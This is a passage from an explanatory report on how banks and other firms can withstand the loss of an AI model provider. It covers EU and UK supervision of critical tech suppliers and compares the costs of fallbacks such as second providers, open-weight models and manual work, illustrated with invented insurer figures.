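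Regulators can demand information from a designated provider, inspect it and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day it refuses, for at most six months. A provider with yearly revenue of $36.5 billion could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the fines enforce access and reporting, and the provider can decline a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to suspend their use of a service, which would cause the interruption the law is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control EU regulators can have over American cloud companies when some of the designated entities are European subsidiaries.

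Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". In July 2026, the Treasury designated the local companies of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, warning that when the same suppliers serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". In November, the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists all nine. None is a specialist model developer, and the government expects the number of designated companies to stay small.

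So no regulator has designated a company for its models, though both lists include Google, which makes them. Britain supervises only particular services, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* specifies that this supervision concerns their resilience. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore has a supervised host. But if Anthropic retired the model or changed its behaviour, the bank would have a problem even with the host working properly.

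Neither regime covers the wholesaler, the retailer or most other firms that build their own software. These firms may benefit if supervision makes a provider more reliable, but no regulator will check whether they can manage without that provider. Banks must also check this themselves, because both regimes leave each firm responsible for its own suppliers.

### What a fallback costs

A firm can prepare for the loss of a model in several ways, and none covers everything.

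| Fallback | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model from another host | A second contract and security review | Retirement, changed behaviour, political cut-off |
| A tested model from another provider | Regular testing and separate prompts | Shared clouds, shortage of capacity |
| An open-weight model under the firm's control | Machines and people to run them | Work that needs a better model |
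| People doing the work by hand | Staff who stay in practice | Large volumes |
| Ordinary code instead of a model | Writing and maintaining it | Work that needs judgement |

In the insurer example, again using invented numbers, three outages a year like the one in October would require about 26 clerk-days of overtime, which would cost roughly $10,000 at $400 a day. Keeping a second provider ready would cost $40,000 a year, so these outages alone wouldn't justify it.

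A long withdrawal could make a second provider worth paying for. If the insurer lost its only suitable model for 13 working days, 9,100 claims would pile up. Overtime would cost about $73,000, and compensation at $100 per late claim would add $910,000. The second provider would be worth having if this happened once in 20 years, when the expected cost would be about $49,000 a year, but not if it happened once in a century. The decision depends mostly on how often long withdrawals happen, which nobody can yet estimate well because frontier models have been on sale for only a few years.

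A firm's second provider may fail at the same time as its first. When Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, broke down on November 18, 2025, users had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude, though the models themselves were still working. When ChatGPT went down on September 3, 2026, Claude, Gemini and Grok also had disruptions, according to Chowdhury (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot*. The four services may have shared a supplier, or users leaving ChatGPT may have overloaded the other three.

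Overload is likely to get worse as more firms make the same plan. Judging by Menlo Ventures' 2026 spending shares, which are only a rough guide to how much computing customers use, the load on OpenAI and Google would rise by almost 70% if half of Anthropic's work moved to them in one morning. Anthropic ran short of computers in the third quarter of 2026 without any such rush. A provider short of computers would presumably serve its regular customers first, so it should help if a firm sends its fallback provider a tenth of its work all year. Doing so also shows whether the fallback still works. Form3, one of the companies Britain designated in November, similarly runs its payment services on several clouds at once.

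A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the queue, and no provider can withdraw the model. Complex Machinery's *Cutting them out* (2026), a newsletter essay, argues that finance chiefs would prefer the fixed cost of a server to unpredictable bills for tokens, and that professional developers already know how to run such models. That is plausible for a software company. A wholesaler with two programmers would find running one harder, and the best open-weight models are too large for a single server. The wholesaler could keep a smaller model for the simplest work and let the rest wait.

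Doing the work by hand protects against every kind of failure, including unforeseen ones, but only for a small part of the volume. It also gets less reliable each year as clerks who remember the old procedure leave. The insurer could turn the model off for an hour on a quiet afternoon to learn whether its clerks can still read a file without help. It would fall about 90 claims behind.
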